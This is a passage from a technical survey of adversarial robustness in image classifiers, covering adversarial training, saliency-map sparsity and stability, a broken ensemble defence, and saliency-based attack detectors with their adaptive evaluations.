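Adversarial training reruns the attack for every batch, because perturbations that fooled the model before a weight update may not fool it afterward. Although the attack is untargeted, training on it also protects against targeted attacks. If no perturbation within the budget changes an image's predicted label, none can produce the wrong label an attacker chose.

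The main drawback of adversarial training is the extra computation. A PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so using $T$ steps multiplies the computation per update by roughly $T+1$. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, which multiplies it by about eight. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) used 20 steps on one dataset and 40 on two others.

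### Accuracy on clean and attacked images

Robust networks also misclassify more unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of clean accuracy for the 186 robust models on RobustBench. The table gives the most robust model in each of its four rankings, and the average loss compared with an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy of best model | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average clean loss, in points |
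|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 |

All four leading models use MeanSparse, a method that adjusts a network's features after training. They date from 2024, as do the newest entries Bunzel found on RobustBench in July 2026. The best CIFAR-10 network has much higher robust accuracy than the 46% Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017, even though it was tested against a stronger attack. The average model does much worse than the leading ones, with 53.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget and 46.7% on ImageNet.

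Adversarial training probably lowers clean accuracy by more than the last column shows, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models in the L∞ rankings used extra training data, and the ImageNet comparison uses ordinary networks trained with an older recipe. Some rankings also have few exact matches, with only nine models for the L2 budget and ten for CIFAR-100.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how large the attacks are. Woods and colleagues compared two robust CIFAR-10 networks using the root-mean-square size of the perturbation, which is its L2 length divided by the square root of the number of pixel values. One network, from Mądry's group, had 90.9% clean accuracy but was no better than guessing once perturbations reached about 0.03. Their own network had only 68.4% clean accuracy but stayed above chance until about 0.07. It became the more accurate of the two at about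 0.013, or an L2 length of 0.72. At the usual L2 limit of 0.5, the network from Mądry's group was still more accurate.

Robust accuracy also depends on the attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 4/255. For 11 of them, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD with 100 steps. A WideResNet was more accurate than a small transformer under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but less accurate under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%), where the difference was only seven photographs.

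### Any wrong label or a chosen one

RobustBench's figures give only a rough ceiling on how often an attacker could make these networks output a randomly chosen label, because AutoAttack counts every wrong label as a success. On the best ImageNet network, AutoAttack reduces accuracy from 78.80% to 62.12%, so it changes the label of about 21% of the correctly classified photographs. An attack with random targets could succeed on a larger share of them only if it found perturbations that AutoAttack misses.

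The actual rate could be far below the ceiling. If an attack could reach ten of the 999 wrong classes from each vulnerable photograph, an attack with a random target would succeed on only 0.2% of the correctly classified photographs. The gap should be smaller on CIFAR-10, which has only nine wrong classes. AutoAttack changes about 20% of the best network's correct labels on CIFAR-10. If an attack could reach two wrong classes from each of those vulnerable images, a random target would work on about 4% of the correctly classified images.

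Carlini and Wagner's measurements on an undefended ImageNet network suggest how the gap arises. Under the L∞ norm, a random target class was on average 1.5 times as far away as the easiest one. If the same ratio held on a robust network, a photograph 3/255 from its nearest wrong class would be about 4.5/255 from a random one. With a budget of 4/255, an untargeted attack would succeed, but an attack aimed at the random class would fail. On an undefended network, both distances are usually well within the budget, so the difference has little effect on success rates.

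A robust ImageNet network reported to resist "95% of targeted attacks" may therefore be weaker than one with 60% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. To compare the two figures, an evaluator would have to run both attacks on the same images with the same budget.

### Perturbations that people can recognise

A targeted attack on a robust network usually needs a larger perturbation. Woods and colleagues measured resistance to attack as the area between two curves of accuracy against perturbation size, the network's and a naive classifier's. For CIFAR-10 networks of the same architecture, the area was 0.0013 after ordinary training and 0.0104 after adversarial training. If the two networks had similar accuracy on clean images, perturbations had to be about eight times as large to reduce the adversarially trained network's accuracy by the same amount.

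These larger perturbations can also look like the target class. Woods and colleagues attacked their robust ImageNet network, which they trained mainly with a penalty that discourages rapid changes in the output, to raise the scores of chosen classes. The attack strengthened a cat's stripes and whiskers to raise the score for "tabby", and darkened the areas around the nose and eyes of a vizsla, a reddish-brown dog, to raise the score for "redbone". They propose using such perturbations as explanations, since each one shows how the image would have to differ for the network's answer to change.

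People can recognise the pattern partly because of the network's robustness, but the perturbation size and the search method also matter. Woods and colleagues point out that the earlier work that first found such features used perturbations much larger than needed to change the label. Zhao and colleagues saw object-like patterns even on undefended networks once they removed the limit on perturbation size. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built perturbations as sums of patterns at several resolutions, and these looked like the target class even on ordinary pretrained classifiers.

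The choice of norm also affects how the perturbation looks. An L∞ attack tends to change every pixel by a similar amount, so its perturbation can cover the whole photograph even when the gradient map highlights only a dog's nose.

### L∞ training as a penalty on the gradient

The gradient maps of adversarially trained networks have fewer strong pixels than the speckled maps of ordinary networks, and they follow the object's shape more closely. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, October 2026) traces the sparsity to the L∞ norm. A one-layer classifier illustrates the link.

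Let the classifier have two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and an output $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ between 0 and 1 on the training images. The loss is the distance from the correct label, $|f(x)-y|$. For an image of class 0, the worst perturbation raises the output as far as the budget allows, which in a linear classifier is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, as in the earlier distance formula. For an image of class 1, the opposite perturbation lowers it by the same amount. In both cases,

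$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} |f(x+\delta)-y| = |f(x)-y| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

Since $w$ is the gradient of $f$, adversarial training here is ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient's L1 norm. In a non-linear network, changing each pixel by at most a small $\varepsilon$ can increase $f$ by at most approximately $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_1$, so the same penalty applies separately at each training image.

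An L1 penalty favours using a few strong pixels over many weak ones. Suppose three pixels differ between the classes by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, and the classifier's output must differ by 0.8. The table compares two sets of weights that achieve this and gives, for each, the largest change in output that an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can cause.

| Weights | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
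| 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.133 | 0.082 |

The classifier is more robust to an L∞ attack if it ignores the two weaker pixels, and its gradient map then highlights a single pixel. It is more robust to an L2 attack if it uses all three pixels.

#### What the theorem assumes

Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with two layers and ReLU units. They let the amount of training data and the width of the network grow without limit, while the budget and the weight decay shrink to zero at matching rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that makes the loss as small as possible and, among all such classifiers, minimises

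$$\text{average of } \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

Here $[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$ measures the network's complexity by the size of the weights it needs, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. For a linear classifier, the expression becomes $\|w\|_1 + \alpha\|w\|_2$.

The proof covers two classes whose images have smooth, overlapping distributions, and it does not cover deep networks. Its objective equals standard adversarial training only for special losses, which do not include cross-entropy. The theorem describes a choice among equally good classifiers as the perturbation budget approaches zero, whereas training with a normal budget lowers clean accuracy by several points. The theorem therefore supports the L1 explanation but does not prove that this explanation accounts for the saliency maps of a real ImageNet network.

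#### What the experiments found

Lunk and colleagues also tested deeper networks. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several perturbation budgets and five random seeds, and used pretrained robust versions of ResNet-50 for ImageNet. On both datasets, adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradient and left more of its entries close to zero, even with small budgets that hardly affected clean accuracy.

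Counting entries below a fixed threshold is a weak test, because halving every entry would also push more of them below it. The Hoyer measure avoids the problem. For a map $M$ with $d$ values, it is

$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \|M\|_1/\|M\|_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

which is 0 if all the values are equally large and 1 if only one differs from zero. Multiplying the whole map by a constant does not change it. The two gradients in the three-pixel example score 1 and 0.14. On a two-layer network that distinguishes frogs from ships, Hoyer sparsity rose from about 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective in the theorem. On the larger networks, it rose with the training budget, a trend that the theorem does not predict because it covers only the limit of a vanishing budget.

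The best evidence for the explanation comes from Lunk and colleagues' experiments with L2 attacks. Training against these attacks instead made the network more robust but did not increase Hoyer sparsity, which fell at larger budgets. Weight decay alone had almost no effect on sparsity. At least on CIFAR-10, then, robustness by itself did not make the maps sparse.

They also drew maps for the wrong classes "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. Again, the maps were sparser and more structured on the robust networks. The theory does not fully cover this case, because its penalty applies to a class's score on images of that class. One photograph is little evidence, but the case is relevant because a user would see a map for a wrong class after a successful targeted attack.

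### Alignment with the image

An earlier explanation, which Etmann and others proposed in 2019, connects robustness to the alignment between the gradient and the image. Their theory covers linear classifiers, and Bhusal and colleagues describe the setting as about the scale of MNIST. The connection follows from the distance formula for linear classifiers. If the classifier adds no constants to its logits, the logit gap is the product of the image with the difference between the source's and the target's gradients. Dividing by the length of that difference gives the L2 distance to the target:

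$$d_2 = \|x\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient difference. For an image of length 10, an angle of 80 degrees gives a distance of 1.7, and an angle of 60 degrees gives 5. Making the classifier more robust on this image therefore means turning its gradient towards the image, so a map of the gradient starts to look like the picture.

This account explains why saliency maps resemble the image, while the L1 account explains why they are sparse, and the two can favour different gradients. Take an image with pixel values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A gradient proportional to the image gives an L2 distance of 1.03 and an L∞ distance of 0.71. A gradient on the first pixel alone gives 0.90 for both. The gradient that copies the image therefore gives more L2 robustness, and the sparse one gives more L∞ robustness. The finding that L2 training doesn't make maps sparser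 is compatible with both accounts.

The alignment argument has weaknesses. Real networks do add constants, and the angle depends on which colour counts as zero. A gradient that copied the image would also fill in bright areas, but Lunk and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which robust networks' maps emphasised shapes and contours. Contrast probably explains some of this emphasis. A perturbation of 4/255 can reverse a faint texture whose values differ by 3/255, but it barely alters an edge where they differ by 100/255. Training on attacked images therefore encourages a network to rely on the edge. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that ordinary networks use patterns a small perturbation can reverse.

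### Sparser maps, with mixed results on stability

In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues tested whether adversarial training also makes maps more stable. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each dataset, they compared an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one with both adversarial training and an extra smoothing block. They averaged the results over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly.

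They measured sparsity with the Gini index. It sorts the absolute values of the map from smallest to largest, $|M|_{(1)}, \dots, |M|_{(d)}$, and computes

$$1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{|M|_{(k)}}{\|M\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}$$

The index is 0 when all pixels have the same score and close to 1 when one pixel has nearly all of it. For input-side stability, they added Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged and computed the structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps. Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the logits $S$:

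$$\text{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{M(x)-M(x')}{M(x)}\right\|}{\|S(x)-S(x')\|}$$

ROS stands for relative output stability, but despite the name, a lower ROS means a more stable map. The maximum is over nearby images with the same predicted label, the division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and a small constant keeps the denominator above zero.

| Dataset and map | Gini: ordinary | Gini: adversarial | Gini: smoothed | ROS: ordinary | ROS: adversarial | ROS: smoothed |
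|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
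| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made every kind of map sparser. The maps also changed less under Gaussian noise on all three datasets, but relative output stability (ROS) got worse in every row of the results table. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the maps of robust networks can change even when the logits stay nearly the same.

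The definition of ROS may produce much of this result. Suppose a small perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its logits by 0.10, a ratio of 2. On a robust network, it changes the map by 15% and the logits by 0.05, a ratio of 3. The robust network's map changes less, but its ROS is worse because the change in its logits is smaller by a larger factor. Sparse maps are also at a disadvantage because many of their scores are near zero, where a change from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as 200%. A worse ROS therefore doesn't mean that a user would see the heatmap change more.

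#### Smoothing the feature maps

The smoothing block blurs the feature maps after the network's first block with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the channels and adds the result to the original features. It differs from the softplus smoothing of Dombrowski and colleagues because it is part of the classifier itself. The motivation comes from a one-layer model, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, for which Bhusal and colleagues show that

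$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \Big(\sup_z |H''(z)|\Big)\,\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|$$

Less curvature in $H$ therefore means a steadier gradient. Nothing in the inequality is specific to blurring, so the argument for the block is mainly experimental.

Smoothing kept the maps sparse and improved SSIM further, but it reversed only part of the rise in ROS that adversarial training caused. For the plain gradient maps, it reversed about 79% of the rise on ImageNette, 65% on Fashion-MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone raised ROS for these maps by 0.22. Placing the smoothing block after the first stage reduced the rise to 0.21, but placing it after the second or third stage gave rises of 0.23 and 0.24, slightly worse than no smoothing.

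Other filters gave less consistent results. On ImageNette, mean and median filters brought ROS below that of the ordinary network for both kinds of map. On Fashion-MNIST, they made ROS for integrated gradients worse than adversarial training alone did.

The ImageNette results are weak evidence about strongly robust networks. Training there used a budget of only 1/255 and PGD steps of 2/255, so each step moved every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of the budget. Clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, and the network classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% and robust accuracy rose from 4.8% to 54.3%. The small increase in sparsity on ImageNette fits the finding that sparsity grows with the training budget.

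None of these measures covers successful targeted attacks. SSIM and ROS compare images with the same predicted label, so they cannot show whether a robust network's saliency map stays on the dog after an attack changes the label to "ostrich".

### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

A saliency map is faithful if it highlights the pixels that the network relies on. An ordinary network's speckled map may be faithful, because such networks respond to faint patterns scattered over the image. A robust network's tidier map can't show what the ordinary network relies on, even if both output the same label.

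Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the highest-scoring pixels step by step, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels and measures how far the network's performance falls. A larger average fall means the highest-scoring pixels were more important to the network's performance.

| Dataset and map | Ordinary | Adversarial | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
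| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

They write that adversarially trained models typically score higher, but this is true in only three of the six rows. On Fashion-MNIST, the plain gradient's Gini index rose from 0.54 to 0.74 while its ROAD score did not improve, so the map became much sparser but no more faithful by this test. The comparison also mixes the effect of the map with that of the network, because a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels will lose more performance whichever pixels are removed. Also measuring each network's performance with random pixels removed would separate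 the two effects.

In *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, Lim, Lee and Kim (2021) used another test. They multiplied an attacked photograph by its saliency map, so that only the highlighted parts remained, and ran the classifier on the result. In their examples, the maps from SmoothGrad and integrated gradients looked plausible on both an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but the remaining parts did not support the class. Their own method, RelEx, gave scores close to 1, but it had an advantage because it searches for a map that makes this score high. The test also darkens most of the photograph, which could lower the score even if the map were right.

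People prefer the cleaner maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which network had produced them. On a five-point scale, the students rated how well the maps explained the network's decision. The average rating was 2.08 for the ordinary network, 2.99 for the adversarially trained one and 3.33 for the smoothed one. Their average ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. When they saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the smoothed network's map as the easiest to understand.

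The students could not check which pixels the networks used, so their ratings measure only how the maps look. This could be a problem if an attack succeeds, because a robust network that classifies a dog as an ostrich may still produce a tidy map, and the ratings suggest that a tidy map makes people more willing to believe the label.

### A defence with readable gradients and little robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations usually look meaningful to people will also be robust. In 2024, they used this idea to build a classifier that needed no adversarial training. It makes four copies of a CIFAR image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, scales them all to full size, and adds noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. The network then classifies the stack of copies as a single input.

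It also makes a prediction from several of its intermediate layers, because an attack that makes the last layer see a car often leaves earlier layers still seeing a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits.
2. Subtract from each class the highest value that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the median or the $k$-th highest value across the layers.

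Suppose an attack fools one of three layers, so that their logits for "dog" and "cat" are (5, 3), (4, 2) and (0, 20). The averages are 3 for "dog" and 8.3 for "cat", so with averaging, the one fooled layer would make the classifier output "cat". The first step of CrossMax turns the logits into (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), and the second step changes nothing here. The medians are 0 for "dog" and −2 for "cat", so the classifier still outputs "dog".

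Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adding some adversarial training raised accuracy to 78% and 51%. Attacks on the model produced recognisable pictures of the target classes, which suggested that its gradients were informative and not masked.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found severe gradient masking in the defence. They trained it with its official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset, averaging over ten runs because the model's output is random. In the table, the plain PGD attack does not build on the row above it, but each of the next three rows adds something to the attack in the row before.

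| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| With CrossMax replaced by an average during the attack | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result of this and a modified Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

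The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a version without CrossMax and transferring the images to the full model. Under CrossMax, each class's score depends on only a few layers at a time, and this set of layers keeps changing during the attack, so the gradient is unreliable. Averaging over random draws reduced the noise. Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack just by taking more steps, so even AutoAttack can greatly overstate the robustness of a randomised defence.

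A check of the original evaluation would have revealed the problem. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the model's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one for only 60% of the images.

Some of the successful perturbations were still recognisable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, but others were not. So although readable gradients are common on robust networks, they do not prove that a network is robust. The defended network still does better than an undefended one would, but its 10.9% is far below the 75% of the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench.

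An early version of the evaluation ran several attacks in a row and measured each budget from the previous attack's result, which allowed perturbations up to ten times too large. Fort found the mistake, and the table gives the corrected figures. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program. They could not test the larger models behind the 72% and 78% claims because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

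## Detecting attacks from changes in the saliency map

A targeted attack usually changes the saliency map along with the label, so a defender could check every map and flag abnormal ones. The experiments that measured these changes compared the attacked image's map with the clean image's map. A deployed detector doesn't have the clean image, so it needs another standard for a normal map. It also has to reduce each map to a number and compare that number with a threshold.

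### NoiseCAM and its forerunner

One possible standard for judging a change in the saliency map is how far random noise moves it. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues, 2023) attacked VGG-16 on ImageNet photographs with DLFuzz, which searches for a wrong label while activating as many neurons as possible. As a control, which most studies of map shifts left out, the researchers also added Gaussian noise to the photographs, with the same mean and standard deviation as each perturbation. They then measured the cosine similarity between the Grad-CAM maps of the original and altered photographs at every convolutional layer. On average, the attack moved the maps further than the noise did.

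A layer counted as compromised if its saliency map shifted more than the median shift under noise. By definition, half of the noisy images exceed that threshold. Adversarial images exceeded it in a given layer about 40% to 80% of the time, depending on the perturbation's strength, so at some strengths the test did no better than chance. Some adversarial images changed the label without compromising any layer.

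The same group then built two detectors and compared them in *NoiseCAM* (Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2023). The first approximates the missing clean image. It compresses the incoming image, treats whatever the compression removed as noise, and makes at least 50 harmless noisy copies to measure how much the saliency map normally changes. The group found this detector unreliable.

The second detector, NoiseCAM, needs no clean image. It works on VGG-16's third convolutional layer and subtracts one kind of class activation map from another:

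$$M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \big(w_k - \max(0,\,g^k_{ij})\big)\,A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is a feature map, $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the predicted class's score at one position, and $w_k$ is the weight that Grad-CAM++ gives the whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 2 both on the object and in the background. If the local gradient is 0.5 on the object and 0 in the background, the difference is 0 on the object and 1 in the background. The map therefore shows activity that position-by-position weights would suppress. A clustering algorithm counts the patches in this map, and more than three trigger an alarm.

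Tan and colleagues ran DLFuzz on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and it found an adversarial perturbation for 48% of them. NoiseCAM caught more attacks than the first detector and was more accurate overall, but it also raised more false alarms. In the paper's examples, NoiseCAM's map was blank for clean photographs and for photographs with Gaussian noise.

These results cover one network and one attack. DLFuzz's perturbations form clusters, unlike Gaussian noise, which is spread evenly, so counting patches may partly detect this clustering. NoiseCAM might do worse against an L∞ attack with PGD, whose perturbations are more evenly spread.

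### ML-LOO and the spread of the scores

A detector can also measure how much the scores within one map vary. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used a leave-one-out map, which sets one pixel value at a time to 0 and records how far the probability of the predicted class $c$ falls:

$$M(i) = P_c(x) - P_c(x_{(i)})$$

The statistic is the interquartile range of the scores, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It was usually larger for adversarial images than for clean ones.

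Confidence alone could produce much of this difference. Suppose there are only two classes, and removing a pixel lowers the predicted class's logit lead by 0.1. Its probability falls by 0.025 if the classes were tied, but by only 0.0001 if the lead was 7. Images near the boundary between two classes therefore have widely spread scores, and attacks that stop as soon as the label flips leave images near that boundary. An attack that continues to high confidence makes the spread small again, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their statistic fails on the resulting images.

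To catch them, ML-LOO also computes maps for neurons in the middle layers, where an attacked image may still look ambiguous. A logistic regression combines the spreads of all these maps into one score. For each attack, Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 adversarial images and their clean originals, then tested it on another 1,000 pairs. The table gives the percentage of adversarial images the detector caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% or 5% of clean images.

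| Data and network | Carlini-Wagner, 1% | Carlini-Wagner, 5% | PGD, 1% | PGD, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 86 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 33 | 84 | 99 | 99 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 33 | 70 | 94 | 99 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 7 | 66 | 21 | 75 |

The detector beat three earlier ones in most of these tests, but its detection rates varied widely. The area under the curve, a common summary score, doesn't show this variation because it averages over all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For PGD on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the detector scored 0.971 but missed almost four in five attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

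### Attributes of a face

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) introduced AmI, a detector of adversarial attacks on face recognition models. It is based on the same idea as detectors that use saliency maps, that a correct prediction should rest on features people recognise, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, but it doesn't produce a heatmap.

AmI, a method for detecting attacks on face recognition networks, first finds the neurons that respond to attributes such as the nose. It pastes other people's noses into a face and records which neurons' activations change, then pastes one nose into several other faces and records which stay the same. Neurons that pass both tests count as nose neurons. AmI then copies the network, strengthening all such attribute neurons in the copy and weakening the rest. If the original and the copy identify a face as different people,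 AmI flags the image as a possible attack.

Tao and colleagues tested seven attacks on VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, with 100 images for each attack setting. AmI caught 94% of the adversarial images on average and raised false alarms on 9.91% of clean ones. For attacks that paste a patch onto the face, strengthening the attribute neurons by itself caught only 8% to 19%, while weakening the other neurons caught 94% to 97%. The weakening step also crops and stretches some of the network's feature maps, so part of AmI's success may come from this distortion and have little to do with facial features such as noses and eyes.

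### What false alarms cost when attacks are rare

If a share $\pi$ of incoming images are attacks, and a detector catches a share $d$ of them and flags a share $f$ of clean images, then the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack and a system using AmI receives 100,000 images. AmI would catch 94 of the 100 attacks. It would also flag 9.91% of the 99,900 clean images, which is about 9,900 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the alarms would be for actual attacks. Reviewing each alarm for two minutes would take about 333 hours.

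A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate would reduce false alarms to 999. At ML-LOO's detection rates for PGD, about 9% of alarms would be real on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and 2% on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 94% of attacks could flag only about one clean image in 1,000.

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Many false alarms are acceptable on a phone, where the owner only has to spend a second or two looking at the camera again, but far fewer are acceptable in a hospital that sends every flagged scan to a specialist.

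### Testing a detector against an attacker who knows about it

An adaptive evaluation assumes an attacker who knows the detector and tries to avoid it. If $D(x)$ is the detector's score, the attacker looks for a small perturbation that minimises

$$L(x+\delta,\,t) + \lambda\,D(x+\delta)$$

An attacker can try to evade a saliency-based detector by minimizing a loss with two terms. The first term pushes the image towards the target label, and the second keeps the detector's score low. The ADV² attack uses a loss of this form, with the distance from a chosen saliency map as the second term.

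Ordinary PGD has no second term, so a detector that catches it is picking up a side effect that the attacker did not try to avoid. In the simple version of ML-LOO, this side effect shrinks if the attacker runs more steps. *GraphRectify* (2026), a study of how to move detectors between networks, notes that attackers who take a detector into account can often evade it, even if it looked reliable in ordinary tests.

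AmI also failed an easier test, in which the attacker did not optimise against the detector. In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) made adversarial images on the original network, then checked whether each one got past AmI. If an image did not, he tried again with another random target. He always succeeded eventually, so he reports AmI's detection rate as 0%.

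Carlini's attack on AmI needed a median of 25 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 3%, so his result is compatible with AmI catching well over 90% of single attempts. The attack still defeats the detector, because an attacker with a copy of AmI can test images privately and submit only one that works. Carlini accepted any wrong name, so his test doesn't show how well the attack works when the attacker needs one particular name and cannot switch targets after a failure.

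Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, criticize Carlini for considering only the images AmI missed. They also say that AmI catches his attack with a different value of $\beta$, the setting for the strength applied to attribute neurons. The first objection is weak, because an attacker needs only the images that get through.

AmI also looks weak once false alarms are counted. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, reran AmI with its published setting, $\beta = 60$, and caught 19% to 66% of images in six tests where Tao and colleagues had reported 85% to 98%. They reproduced the published rates only by choosing $\beta$ separately for different attacks, with values from 8 to 19, but a defender does not know in advance which attack to tune for. With $\beta = 5$, AmI caught every adversarial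 image in their rerun of Carlini's attack, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 altered images that the network still classified correctly.

### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

A search found no map-based detector from 2025 or 2026 that had passed an adaptive test, though one may exist. Two recent detectors of other kinds underwent such tests.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to check its labels. The training uses adversarial images that fool both the classifier and the second network. The detection score is 1 minus the probability that the second network assigns to the classifier's label. Each class has its own threshold, set so that 95% of clean images score below it.

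Their adaptive attacks were targeted and used ResNet-18. They kept 1,000 images that the classifier had assigned to the target label, spread evenly over ten targets, and measured the percentage that also passed the detector. The table gives these percentages, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | Carlini-Wagner style, L2 budget of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 95.6 |
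| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51.3 | 37.6 |

The detector missed more than half of the L∞ attacks on each of the three datasets, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that the other detectors they attacked in the same way did substantially worse.

They read the L2 results as a weakness against unfamiliar kinds of perturbation, but the size of the L2 budget may explain part of them. An L2 length of 3 can change every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 14/255, well above the L∞ limit of 8/255. In a full-size STL-10 photograph, which has nine times as many values, the same length can change each one by less than 5/255. The detector did worst where the L2 budget allowed larger changes per value.

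*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares the late-layer features of a batch of images with those of a clean reference set, measuring how widely the features spread and how they react to random noise. The method guarantees a chosen false-alarm rate when the clean queries come from the same distribution as the reference set. It detected attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255 almost every time from batches of only ten images, and Zhou, Tian and colleagues report that it also withstood an adaptive attack.

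An alarm from USAD does not show which image is adversarial, and a harmless change in the incoming images, such as new lighting, could also trigger an alarm. The lowest share of adversarial images in its mixed-batch tests was 20%. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, a batch of ten that contained an attack would usually contain only one, so USAD would have to detect a share of 10%.

### What a person can conclude from a heatmap

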